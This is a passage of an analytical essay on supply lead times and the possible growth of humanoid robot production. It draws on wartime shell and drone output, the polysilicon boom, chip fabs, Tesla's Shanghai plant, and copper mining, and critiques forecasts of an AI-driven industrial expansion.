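Aluminium wire also breaks sooner than copper when it bends repeatedly, which rules it out for many of the cables that cross a robot's joints. A motor maker switching to aluminium would have to redesign the windings and connections, then repeat its customers' qualification tests, which could easily take a year or more.

Robot makers would benefit even if they kept using copper. If builders and power companies replaced a million tonnes of copper with aluminium, they would free enough copper for 100 million humanoids. The switch would require about half a million tonnes of aluminium, less than 1% of annual world production. Many manufacturers already sell aluminium cable, so much of the switch could happen faster than opening a new copper mine.

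## How have suppliers responded to past jumps in demand?

Firms that assemble a product have sometimes responded to a jump in demand within a year or two, but the makers of its materials have often taken three to seven years. Ukraine's drone makers nearly tripled their output in 2024. US output of artillery shells rose about 2.6-fold in the two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then stalled. A new US plant for the explosive inside the shells is due to open seven years after the invasion. In the 2000s, makers of solar-grade silicon took about four years to catch up with demand, then built so much capacity that the price fell by almost 90%.

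### How much faster does output grow after a shock?

Denain and Rivière compared growth before and after six demand shocks, four of them from the Second World War. Their figures are yearly multipliers, so 1.7 means each year's output was 1.7 times the previous year's. The final column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
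| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| World drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, but that range covers only the four cases in the middle of their table. Their summary limits the range to "the most comparable cases", yet one of its examples is Ukraine-war drones, which had a factor of only 1.2. The range also leaves out synthetic rubber, the only material among the six cases. There is good reason to treat rubber separately, since a high multiplier is easy to reach when an industry starts from almost nothing, but humanoid robots are also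 starting from a tiny base.

The two omitted cases, drones and rubber, make a large difference to forecasts. Output of robotic arms now doubles every 98 months, which means it is multiplied by about 1.09 each year. If that yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, output would double every 10 to 20 months. Using the drone figure, the doubling time would be 32 months, and using the rubber figure, it would be 5 months.

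A yearly multiplier also leaves out any delay before growth begins. According to Denain and Rivière, synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with huge government funding. Output rose in all six cases, mostly because a government at war was paying, so we can learn little from them about shocks in which suppliers decided not to expand.

### Drones made from parts that already existed

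Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and it plans to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The yearly multipliers are about 2.8, 1.8 and 1.75, all far above the 1.32 in the table. The table labels the 1.32 as growth in first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers by live video, but it looks more like the rate for all drones, including consumer models.

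Assembly was easy to expand. Volunteers built drones in home workshops, and registrations of new aircraft companies, nearly all of them in the drone business, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025). The companies bought motors, batteries, cameras and electronics largely from China, whose factories already made them for other customers. China also supplied about 90% of the optical fibre for drones steered by cable.

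This speed made the drones less consistent. Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models, built to varying standards. In December 2024 the government began requiring certificates for new models, and OSW reports that the rule lengthened purchasing times.

By 2026, factory capacity no longer seemed to limit drone deliveries. Ukraine could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). The armed forces expected to receive 3 million in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). Front-line brigades still had far fewer than they needed, so the army's budget was probably limiting deliveries, unless the official capacity figure is too high.

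Robot makers are in a similar position today for parts such as cameras and batteries, but not for precision reducers.

### Shells, and the chemical plants behind them

A 155 mm shell, the standard heavy artillery round of NATO armies, needs a forged steel body, about 10 kg of explosive such as TNT, and a separate propellant charge to fire it. The United States made 14,000 shells a month in early 2022 and about 36,000 by mid-2024, according to Reuters' *Years of miscalculations by US, NATO led to dire shell shortage* and Breaking Defense's *Army 'hitting stride' with 155mm production* (2025). The goal was 100,000 a month by October 2025, but output was still 36,000 in March 2026. Output grew about 50% a year until mid-2024, but less than 30% a year over the whole four years. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026).

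European figures are harder to judge because officials mostly publish capacity rather than output. The European Union made 300,000 to 400,000 shells in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). Officials put capacity at a million a year by January 2024. Member states promised Ukraine a million rounds, including some missiles, by March 2024 and delivered them eight months late.

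By early 2024 at the latest, supplies of explosives and propellant were limiting shell production in Europe. An earlier *Financial Times* report had warned that a lack of them could delay production by up to three years, according to Militarnyi's *European companies lack components to manufacture ammunition*. In March 2024 the EU put about three quarters of a €513 million programme into producing the two materials, which the European Commission's *The Commission allocates €500 million to ramp up ammunition production* called bottlenecks. The projects were to add at least 4,300 tonnes of explosives a year. At 10 kg a shell, 4,300 tonnes fills 430,000 shells, less than half of the extra million a year that the EU wanted by the end of 2025. Explosives for the rest would have to come from imports or other projects.

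A plant in Poland was the only remaining TNT producer in Europe or North America. It made about 10,000 tonnes a year, enough for a million shells if armies used it for nothing else. The last American plant had closed in 1986, the last German one in 1990 and the last British one in 2008.

In the United States, propellant charges soon became the main obstacle to reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Major General John Reim, who oversees the Army's ammunition production. The country couldn't make the grade of nitrocellulose that the charges require, so it imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. The Army also revived an older charge that uses a different grade. Nitrocellulose is made from cotton linters, the short fibres left on cotton seeds, and China is the main producer of linters (Kyiv Independent).

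By July 2026 the tightest limit on American artillery shell production was the supply of steel bodies. The Army had ordered production lines for a plant in Mesquite, Texas, in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. By March 2026 the plant hadn't produced a single body that met the specification, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). The contractor, General Dynamics, is now replacing the plant's machines, which were designed for an older shell. It had adapted them because they were available and this seemed quicker than ordering new ones.

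Without Mesquite, the other three plants can supply bodies for 71,000 shells a month. The factories that fill and pack the shells should be able to handle 140,000 a month by the end of 2027, so about half of that capacity could go unused for lack of bodies. Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026) reports the opposite imbalance in Europe, where forging capacity is growing faster than supplies of explosives and propellant.

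The table gives the times for the new plants. The dates for Kentucky come from Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*, those for Finland from the explosives maker FORCIT (2025), and those for Lithuania from the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *AB Detonas will invest in the defence industry*.

| Plant | Start | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT, Graham, Kentucky | contract, November 2024 | completion in February 2029 (planned) | 51 months |
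| TNT, Pori, Finland | purchase contract, September 2025 | 2028 (planned) | 28 to 39 months |
| TNT, northern Lithuania, 1,000 tonnes a year | construction, 2025 (planned) | within two years (planned) | up to 24 months, without design |
| Shell bodies, Mesquite, Texas | order, November 2022 | none by March 2026 | more than 40 months |

A new TNT plant therefore takes roughly two and a half to four years once someone has committed to it, about as long as a plant for the specialty chemicals that chipmakers buy. Expanding an existing site can be quicker. The French company Eurenco had a new propellant line running at its Bergerac site by March 2025, three years after the invasion, according to Reuters' *Ukraine war leads France to restore gunpowder production* (2025). But even experienced producers can be slow. A project to replace an old propellant plant in Virginia, which began well before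 the war, was a decade late by 2024 and had nearly doubled in cost.

Much of the delay in Kentucky came before the Army signed the contract, 33 months after the invasion. Construction and commissioning are due to take another 51 months. If the Army had signed within six months of the invasion, the same plant would be due by late 2026.

### The polysilicon boom and bust

Private suppliers without wartime orders can wait even longer before building, relative to how long construction takes. Polysilicon is very pure silicon, the raw material for chips and most solar panels. Until the early 2000s, chipmakers bought most of it, a fairly steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, according to pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?* (2021). Germany raised its solar subsidies in 2004, and by the middle of the decade solar companies were buying almost half the world's supply.

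Established silicon producers were slow to expand because the technology bust of 2001 had left them with too much capacity, and a new plant took about three years to get going. The contract price of solar-grade silicon rose from $40 a kilogram in 2004 to more than $200 in 2008. The spot price, which buyers without long-term contracts had to pay, peaked at $475 in April 2008.

The largest polysilicon producers and new Chinese companies then both added supply. The four largest producers planned to add more than 17,000 tonnes of capacity in 2008 alone, over two thirds of what the chip industry used in a year, according to PV Tech's *Polysilicon shortages to end in 2008, reports Frost & Sullivan*. In China, the number of producers rose from two in 2005 to 41 in 2010 (Bernreuter, 2024, *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market*). Many of their plants could make only 300 to 1,500 tonnes a year, but together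 they were enough to create a glut.

By 2010 the spot price had fallen to $55. The financial crisis had also hurt solar demand, but the new plants kept prices low afterwards. From late 2010 the glut forced about 135,000 tonnes of mostly Chinese capacity out of the market, more than five times the chip industry's yearly demand before the boom. More than 40 plants had closed by early 2013, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis*.

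Suppliers overshoot because plants take a long time to build. During construction, the price stays high and attracts more builders, none of whom can see how much capacity the others will add. When the price falls, owners of half-built plants usually finish them, since stopping would waste the money already spent. Economists call this a pork cycle, after farmers who all breed more pigs when pork is expensive and then bring them to market at the same time. From 1981 to 2004, the polysilicon market took seven to eight years to swing from shortage to glut, or back, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market*.

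Knowing about the cycle has not prevented it. During another polysilicon shortage in March 2022, a Chinese industry association warned producers that overbuilding would cause a price collapse. When the price began to fall a year later, ten Chinese companies were still preparing to start up new plants with a combined capacity of 945,000 tonnes (Bernreuter Research's *The crash of the polysilicon price was merely a matter of time*).

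Even so, solar companies ended up with more cheap silicon than they could use, after paying very high prices for about four years. A rush to build reducer plants could likewise leave robot makers with plenty of cheap reducers after a period of high prices, but it could also bankrupt some of the plants' owners.

### Why suppliers wait

A supplier deciding whether to build a plant cares about demand in the years after it opens, which current orders may not predict. Shell makers face this problem now. A Czech-led programme that buys ammunition for Ukraine delivered 1.8 million rounds in 2025 but, as of May, had contracts for only about 1 million in 2026. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, received 6% less in new orders and framework contracts for weapons and ammunition in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Großwald notes that Rheinmetall now aims to reach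 1.5 million shells a year in 2030 instead of 2027.

During a shortage, orders also become a poor guide to what customers need. Suppose a robot maker needs 1,000 gearboxes but orders 1,000 from each of three suppliers, planning to keep the first delivery and cancel the rest. Orders now total 3,000. If all three suppliers expand to fill them, two will have added capacity that the robot maker doesn't need. Suppliers who remember such cancellations, as makers of mature chips may, will be skeptical of even genuine orders.

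A simple calculation shows how much confidence a supplier needs. A plant costs 100 and earns 30 a year, paid at the end of each year, and the owner could earn 10% interest elsewhere. If demand lasts eight years, the earnings are worth 160 today:

30 × (1 − 1.1^−8) / 0.1 ≈ 160

The owner gains 60. If demand lasts only two years, the earnings are worth 52 and the owner loses 48. With *p* as the chance that demand lasts, building pays on average only if

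60*p* > 48(1 − *p*), or *p* > 48/108 ≈ 44%

An owner who thinks the boom is 40% likely to last will therefore stay out, even though the product is scarce and today's profits are high.

The longer a plant takes to build, the more confident the owner must be that demand will last. If the owner pays the 100 today but the plant takes two years to open, all the earnings arrive two years later and are worth 17% less. The gain shrinks to 32 and the loss grows to 57, so the chance of lasting demand has to exceed 64% to justify building.

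Owners may also have a better choice than building now. Go back to the plant that opens at once, and suppose that in a year it will be clear whether demand will last. At a 60% chance, building now is worth 17 on average:

0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 48 ≈ 17

An owner that waits builds only if the news is good. It then has seven years of earnings instead of eight, and the gain is worth 42 today, so waiting is worth about 25 on average (0.6 × 42). Waiting is the better choice unless the chance of lasting demand exceeds about 72%. The case for waiting is weaker if a rival might take the customers in the meantime, which may help explain why new Chinese firms rushed into polysilicon while established producers held back.

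### What buyers can do about it

In the same example, a customer can remove the owner's risk of a loss by promising to buy the plant's output for five years at a price that keeps earnings at 30 a year. Those earnings are worth 114, so the owner gains 14 even if other demand disappears after two years, and still gains 60 if that demand lasts. With a four-year guarantee, the owner could lose 5. If the plant takes two years to build, the owner could lose 6 even with a five-year guarantee, and would need a six-year guarantee to avoid a loss.

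Real guarantees often run longer. In September 2025 the Finnish Defence Forces agreed to a €189 million contract to buy TNT between 2028 and 2037 from FORCIT's planned plant in Pori (Helsinki Times, *Finland to build TNT plant in Pori under €189 million defence contract*). By July 2026 the plant was under construction and still due to start production in 2028 (FORCIT, 2026).

A customer can also pay in advance. The US Army is going further by paying for the Kentucky TNT plant, and had put in $404 million of a maximum $435 million by June 2026. With this kind of funding, the supplier hardly needs to worry about future demand, but the buyer carries more of the risk that the plant will be late or won't work. The Army faced that risk at Mesquite, where it spent close to $500 million before General Dynamics agreed to contribute. Finland is better protected if it pays only for TNT that FORCIT delivers.

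Price floors address a different risk, that demand will last but a glut will push prices too low. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, the American magnet maker, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference, according to the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. The floor was more than $40 a kilogram above the Chinese market price at the time. At a gap of $40, every 1,000 tonnes would cost the government $40 million.

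The same agreement is a recent case of a customer investing in its supplier. The Pentagon bought $400 million of new preferred shares in MP Materials, which gave it a 15% stake and made it the largest shareholder, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). An investor shares in the profits if demand lasts, which makes the risk of losses easier to accept. The package also helped attract private money. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in financing, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*.

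Governments that don't want the product themselves can offer grants. The EU's ammunition programme contributed €513 million to projects worth about €1.4 billion, or 37% of the cost. A grant covering the same share would cut the owner's cost in the example from 100 to 63, and the plant that opens at once would then be profitable on average even if the chance of lasting demand were only about 10%.

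Most of these buyers are governments, which will still be able to pay if demand falls. A robot maker's guarantee is worth less, because a collapse in robot sales, when the supplier would need the guarantee most, could also bankrupt the robot maker. Suppliers will probably put more trust in a guarantee from a large company with other income, and ask a young robot maker for cash in advance.

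## How far could money, AI and robot labour shorten the wait?

An American chip fab that now takes about five years to reach full output could probably get there in under four with methods that Taiwanese builders already use. It might take a little over two if AI and robots removed every administrative delay and tripled the speed of construction. Going much below two years would require faster chipmaking, because each wafer spends about three months in the fab. Robot assembly plants could save less time, since the fastest plants of this kind already start production within a year of groundbreaking. Extra money can shorten some waits, but it mostly lets companies build more plants at the same time.

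### Which delays could disappear

For part of a lead time, no work happens because the project may be waiting for a permit office to reach its application, a bidding round to close, or a single-shift crew to return in the morning. Construction, installation and commissioning (testing and adjusting new equipment until it runs properly) can go faster with more workers, prefabricated sections or a design the builders have used before. Other processes, such as the hardening of concrete, take about the same time however many people or robots work on them.

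Suppose the work that can go faster now takes *C* months and speeds up by a factor of *k*, while another *F* months are fixed. Once the pure waiting has gone, the lead time is

*C*/*k* + *F*

For an American fab, permits and design take about 14 months, the work from groundbreaking to the first production wafers about 30, and ramp-up about 18, or 62 in all. Assume that AI makes the first 14 months negligible, and that ramp-up consists of six rounds of correction, each as long as the three-month wafer cycle. Tripling the speed of construction and installation then gives

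30/3 + 18 = 28 months

Working tenfold faster instead of threefold would save only another seven months. Halving the wafer cycle would save nine months. With Taiwan's average times and the same ramp-up, the total is about 45 months without any AI or robots.

### Times that physics and chemistry set

- **Concrete** takes about a month to reach its full design strength, because cement hardens through a slow reaction with water. This delays a project less than it seems to. Ordinary concrete has around two thirds of that strength after a week, so crews can carry on building, and they can also use steel frames or sections cast elsewhere in advance.
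- **Furnace linings** in smelters and glassworks contain water when they are new. Operators heat them slowly, often over a week or more, because trapped water would otherwise turn to steam and crack the lining.
- **Reliability tests**, such as the 1,000-hour test for car chips, have to run their full time. Testing ten times as many chips for 100 hours each would not reveal a fault that appears after 900. Chipmakers already use heat to speed up ageing, but too much heat causes faults that would never occur in normal use.

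Wafers spend much of their three-month production cycle waiting for machines, so part of that time could be cut. In the simplest model of a queue, a job that needs *s* hours of processing spends *s*/(1 − *u*) hours at a machine that is busy for a share *u* of the time. At 90% busy, the job takes 10*s*, and at 70% it takes 3.3*s*. A fab that ran its machines 70% of the time instead of 90% could therefore cut this time to a third, but it would lose 22% of its output. Better scheduling could shorten the queues without that loss, and AI might be good at it. Chipmakers can also move test wafers to the front of the queue during ramp-up, when quick corrections are most valuable.

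### Why Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days, or eight months, or ten

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of a fast build, but accounts differ on how long it took. China's state news agency, Xinhua, counted 168 working days from permits to the electricity connection, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), which converted this to about six months. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020), a list from a professional body for project managers, also gives 168 working days. At five working days a week, that is just under eight months.

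Denain and Rivière also give eight months, but they count from groundbreaking to trial production, which took longer according to Tesla's own dates. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) puts groundbreaking in January 2019 and readiness for production in October, which it describes as ten months. Eight months is closer to the time from groundbreaking to the building's official inspection, which it passed in August.

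| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking, January 2019 | building passes inspection, August 2019 | 7 months |
| Groundbreaking, January 2019 | trial production, October 2019 | 9 to 10 months |
| Agreement with Shanghai's government, July 2018 | trial production, October 2019 | 15 months |
| Agreement with Shanghai's government, July 2018 | about 8,000 cars a week, end of 2020 | 29 months |

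Tesla listed the plant's initial capacity as 150,000 cars a year, or about 3,000 a week. The plant made around 1,000 a week in early 2020 and must have passed 3,000 later that year, so its capacity lead time was roughly two years.

Much of the speed came from the government. Tesla won the land in October 2018, three weeks after the city advertised it, and had a construction permit by the end of December. The land contract allowed three years before production had to start. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar told Bloomberg Businessweek that the quick regulatory approval surprised him. State-owned banks provided loans. Crews also worked several shifts.

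Tesla also had the advantage of already making the same car in California. Only about 30% of the car came from China at first, so the plant could open before most local suppliers had added capacity. A robot maker that opened a plant as quickly would still need someone to supply the parts.

Wang Hao, the president of Tesla China, said in April 2026 that the Shanghai operation would help Tesla mass-produce its humanoid robots, but did not explain how, according to AP's *Tesla leader believes Shanghai factory operations will play a role* (2026). Elon Musk had written in January that early output of the robot, Optimus, would be "agonizingly slow" because almost everything in it is new, and that production ramps up more slowly when there are more new parts and steps (Fortune, 2026).

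### Why robot plants are quicker than fabs and mines

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new plant in China takes six to nine months. Tesla took longer than six months in Shanghai, so the upper end of the range has better support. In the West, a new plant usually takes two years or more, but converting a car plant is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to convert 3 million square feet at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric cars. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the projects without help from very advanced AI.

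An assembly plant is mostly a large shed with power, conveyors and workstations. It needs no clean room, and its tolerances are far looser than a chip fab's. Workers can often see within hours whether a robot was assembled correctly, while a fab's engineers may wait three months to see the result of a change. Mine builders have to deal with the rock, water and slopes at each deposit, so they can't simply repeat the last design.

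The quickest projects in other industries also had something ready in advance, such as the finished study for Huayou Cobalt's lithium mine or the process that TSMC already runs in Tainan. A company in a hurry can pay for such preparation before it knows whether it will need the plant.

### Binder's robot-built economy

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy run entirely by AI and robots could expand. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The result depends partly on how long new plants take to build. Binder puts current best practice for a large plant at about six months, citing Tesla's "168 days", and suggests that robot crews could build one in three to six months.

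Because the 168 days were working days, robot crews would have to beat the actual record by more than Binder supposed. He also halves the construction time in his calculations, because the first materials sit idle for the whole build and the last for almost none of it. Halving correctly measures how long money is tied up on average, but a customer still has to wait for the entire build.

Binder later gave each industry its own delays and made these assumptions about an economy with very capable AI:

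- Delays depend on how long things take to make, without any queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to build, for example, even though buyers now wait years for one.
- Permits and other administration take no time.
- Robot crews work around the clock, use many prefabricated parts, and match the fastest builds anyone has demonstrated.
- Commissioning goes about three times faster in 19 industries where it takes long, including mining, chemicals and chipmaking. Most production cycles also become three times shorter.
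- Concrete, furnace linings, chemical catalysts and the gradual improvement of chip yields still impose minimum times.

A calculation that leaves out queues is a poor guide to the first years of a boom, though it makes sense for an economy in which every supplier has had time to grow along with its customers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and builders early in the boom, and says that the machine tools needed to make robots would be in short supply.

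The assumption about permits has a partial precedent in Shanghai, where Tesla got a construction permit about three months after the land was advertised. But that was one project with strong government support. Binder accepts that regulation would slow things down, but argues that builders would move to places with looser rules. That could work for robot plants and even fabs. But a copper deposit can't move, so its owner has to win over local people and officials or let a different mine supply the metal.

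Taiwan builds fabs around the clock, which gives some idea of how much continuous work speeds up construction. A 168-hour week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour one, but by Exyte's figures Taiwanese crews build only about 1.8 times as fast as American ones, and some of that advantage comes from experience. Robots might do better than tired night shifts, but to build three times as fast, most builders would need a much larger speedup than Taiwan's.

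A threefold speedup in commissioning has the weakest support. ASML's effort to assemble and test its EUV machines faster amounts to a speedup of about 1.4 times, and the shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, had made no acceptable shell bodies almost two years after opening. A threefold speedup seems most plausible for a plant that copies one already running well, because its staff would know most of the faults in advance.

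Binder's minimum times are reasonable, and his method is useful for finding out what could happen if nearly everything went right. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly wrote that the analysis shows that such an expansion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

### AI and robots in construction, permitting and exploration

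McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* says large-scale use of humanoids in construction may be a decade away, partly because they have trouble moving around busy, unstructured sites, although recent advances could bring the date forward. Binder's robot building crews would include self-driving excavators and cranes, so they don't depend on humanoids. Companies can also do more of the work in factories, where robots already perform well, and bring finished sections to the site.

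Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up factory building and parts production only after the first few waves of robot production. Robot labour would therefore do little to help build the plants that suppliers need early in a boom. AI that directs human workers could help sooner. Forethought argues that such direction alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, but few industries have grown nearly that fast, even in wartime.

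AI could write a permit application or an environmental report in days, but wildlife and water surveys for a mine usually have to run for at least a full year to cover every season. Officials could use AI to check applications faster, but opponents could also use it to write objections. Neither would have much changed the Resolution copper project's wait for its land exchange, which lasted more than 11 years.

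AI could help geologists choose where to drill. If it doubled the share of copper exploration holes in the United States that give significant results, from 27% to 54%, explorers could find as much copper with half the drilling. That would lower costs and might bring forward discoveries that would become mines in the 2040s. It would do little for supply in the next few years, when most new copper will come from deposits that companies have already found. Most of those deposits still lack engineering studies, and AI would help more by speeding those up.

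### A chip engineer's much lower estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung chip plant in the United States has made a far more cautious estimate than Binder's. The engineer estimated that if AI suddenly became able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip production would grow 20 to 30% faster over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. World chip capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%, and capacity for advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2% instead of 14%. After three years, world chip capacity would be only 4 to 6% higher than it would have been otherwise.

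The engineer gives several reasons. ASML and its suppliers can't quickly make many more EUV machines. Raising the yield of a new process requires running real wafers, because no simulation fully captures how its thousands of steps interact, and some defects appear only in volume production. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but the next batch would still take months.

Robots would add little inside a working fab, because automatic systems already move and process the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before relying on it. The engineer doesn't think a shortage of technicians would last, since entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks. This argument is mostly about running fabs, and robots could add more by building them and making parts for their machines.

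The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the analysis of today's bottlenecks, based on more than three years' work in fabs, but much less confident about what such powerful AI could do. The engineer calls the figure of 20 to 30% "ultimately a guess". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* supports the general point, judging that chip production probably has the longest delays of the ways AI could help improve AI.

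### How much extra capacity money could buy

The estimate's 7% baseline is a larger weakness than its uncertainty about AI, because it reflects how much chipmakers choose to invest at the sales they expect rather than a physical limit. Binder expects capital to "flood in" once AI can do human work, and a chipmaker with enough money can start several fabs at once. The number of fabs that open each year equals the number under construction divided by the years each one takes, so building more at once raises that number even if each fab takes just as long.

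If the world had 100 fabs and another 21 under construction, each taking three years to build, seven would open every year and the number of fabs would grow by 7% a year. If AI cut construction to two years and the number of building sites stayed the same, 10.5 would open each year. If money doubled the number of sites and construction still took three years, 14 would open each year, but not until three years after the spending began. Doing both would raise the number to 21 a year.

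The engineer said that it would be a reason to reconsider if ASML raised its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML is studying a much smaller increase for 2028, to about 110 standard machines. That would still be a rise of about 70% in two years, mainly in response to large orders.

Builders are scarce too. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At 2,000 builders per plant, they estimate that 40,000 would be needed. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* gives a much higher ratio for data centres, about 1,500 skilled tradespeople per 250,000 square feet. At that rate, the robot factories would need 660,000. The real number should be much closer to 40,000, because data centres contain far more wiring and cooling than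 assembly plants, and crews can move from one site to the next. PwC's ratio may be the better guide for fabs, which are also full of wiring and pipes.

PwC says that data centres, chipmakers and power companies are already competing for these workers, which raises wages and costs. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission large construction projects, says that its industry can build almost anything, but not everything at once. Electrical equipment is also scarce, and a 60-day delay in one component can hold up billions of dollars of construction.

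Companies don't always pay for speed, even when it is very valuable. Finishing a one-gigawatt AI data centre six months earlier or later can change revenue by more than $2 billion, according to Duke University, yet owners and builders still negotiate contracts and staff projects as they did for slower industries. A robot maker could offer a supplier a large bonus for finishing early, and pay for extra shifts and spare equipment. If the supplier were waiting for a thread grinder or a transformer, the bonus would have little effect unless the maker of that equipment got a share and could produce more.

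## Do long lead times cap how fast robot production can grow?

Long lead times probably don't permanently cap robot production. They delay the first response to a jump in demand, often by several years, and then slow growth. How much they slow it depends on how much of the economy has to wait. Robot output could double every year even if mines take three years to build, but only if someone starts building them well before robot makers need the metal. Three years after a large jump in demand, humanoid production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year, and precision parts would probably limit it before chips or metals did.

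### Could the number of robots double every year?

Davidson and Hadshar reached Forethought's estimate of a doubling time of about a year in two ways. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it.

One way to estimate how fast robot production could grow is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about 48% of the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. They make a small correction for the time needed to build complex factories, and estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

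The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But doubling that quickly would mean building factories in weeks and recovering their cost in months instead of about ten years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raised the estimate to between one and two years. They then lowered it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and office staff whose pay is part of a robot's price.

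The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on rough adjustments by a factor of two or more. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Both estimates also assume that owners reinvest everything the robots produce. In the comments on Forethought's post, Davidson acknowledged that people now consume about 80% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if that continued. Binder, who also estimates a doubling time of about a year, calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He expects competition between countries and companies to push reinvestment above half.

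### If a mine takes three years, start eight times as many

One reader of Forethought's post objected that mines are far too slow for this, because exploration and studies alone take more than a decade.

Davidson replied that robots could still double every year even if a mine takes three years to build, because companies can start enough mines to multiply capacity by eight in each three-year cycle (2³ = 8). More of the robots would have to work on mines, but he expects this to be manageable because mines cost much less than manufacturing's other buildings and machines.

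The arithmetic is right, but someone has to pay for the mines before the metal is needed. At that pace, seven mines' worth of capacity must be under construction for every mine in operation. On S&P Global's list of major copper deposits discovered since 1990, 98 are in production and 17 are under construction or preparing to open, or about one for every six in production. Davidson's plan would require a ratio roughly 40 times as high.

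The same reader asked how anyone would finance so many mines if AI drove up interest rates. Davidson accepted that this would raise costs, but answered that companies with such capable AI would have enormous revenue and could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. That might work for a robot company that owned its mines. A conventional mining company would probably want advance payment or a long contract, because if growth stopped, it would be left with seven unwanted mines for every one it needed.

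The companies also need enough known deposits. S&P Global's list has fewer than two unmined deposits for every operating mine, so opening all of them would less than triple the number of mines. Bigger pits and older deposits would add more, but the ore would soon run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts world copper reserves, the ore worth mining today, at 980 million tonnes and yearly output at about 23 million. At eight times that output, the reserves would last about five years. Explorers would have to find and study many more deposits, which is slow work that Davidson's three-year figure leaves out.

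If capacity doubled every year for the 16 years it takes to bring a mine from discovery to production, it would grow 65,536-fold (2¹⁶). World copper mining can't grow nearly that much, because doubling total output every year would use up the 5 to 6 billion tonnes of copper that geologists think exist, including undiscovered ore, in about eight years.

Production of robots alone could keep doubling for much longer, because it uses so little copper today. If manufacturers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 with 10 kg of copper each, they need 500 tonnes. After ten yearly doublings they would need 512,000 tonnes, about 2% of present mine output. After 16 doublings they would be building over 3 billion robots a year and would need about 33 million tonnes, 1.4 times present output. Mining companies would therefore see roughly a decade of rapid robot growth before it had much effect on the copper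 market. They would have less warning if the robots were also building power grids, factories and vehicles.

### How much a wait slows growth

Binder uses a simple model to show what a delay does to a self-reproducing economy. Suppose the economy makes only one thing, capital, which stands for robots, factories and mines together. Each unit of capital makes *r* new units a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to enter service. The capital that enters service today is therefore what the economy started *L* years ago, when it had less capital, *K*, to work with:

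d*K*/d*t* = *r* × *K*(*t* − *L*)

If capital grows steadily at a rate *g*, the stock *L* years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*). Substituting this gives

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

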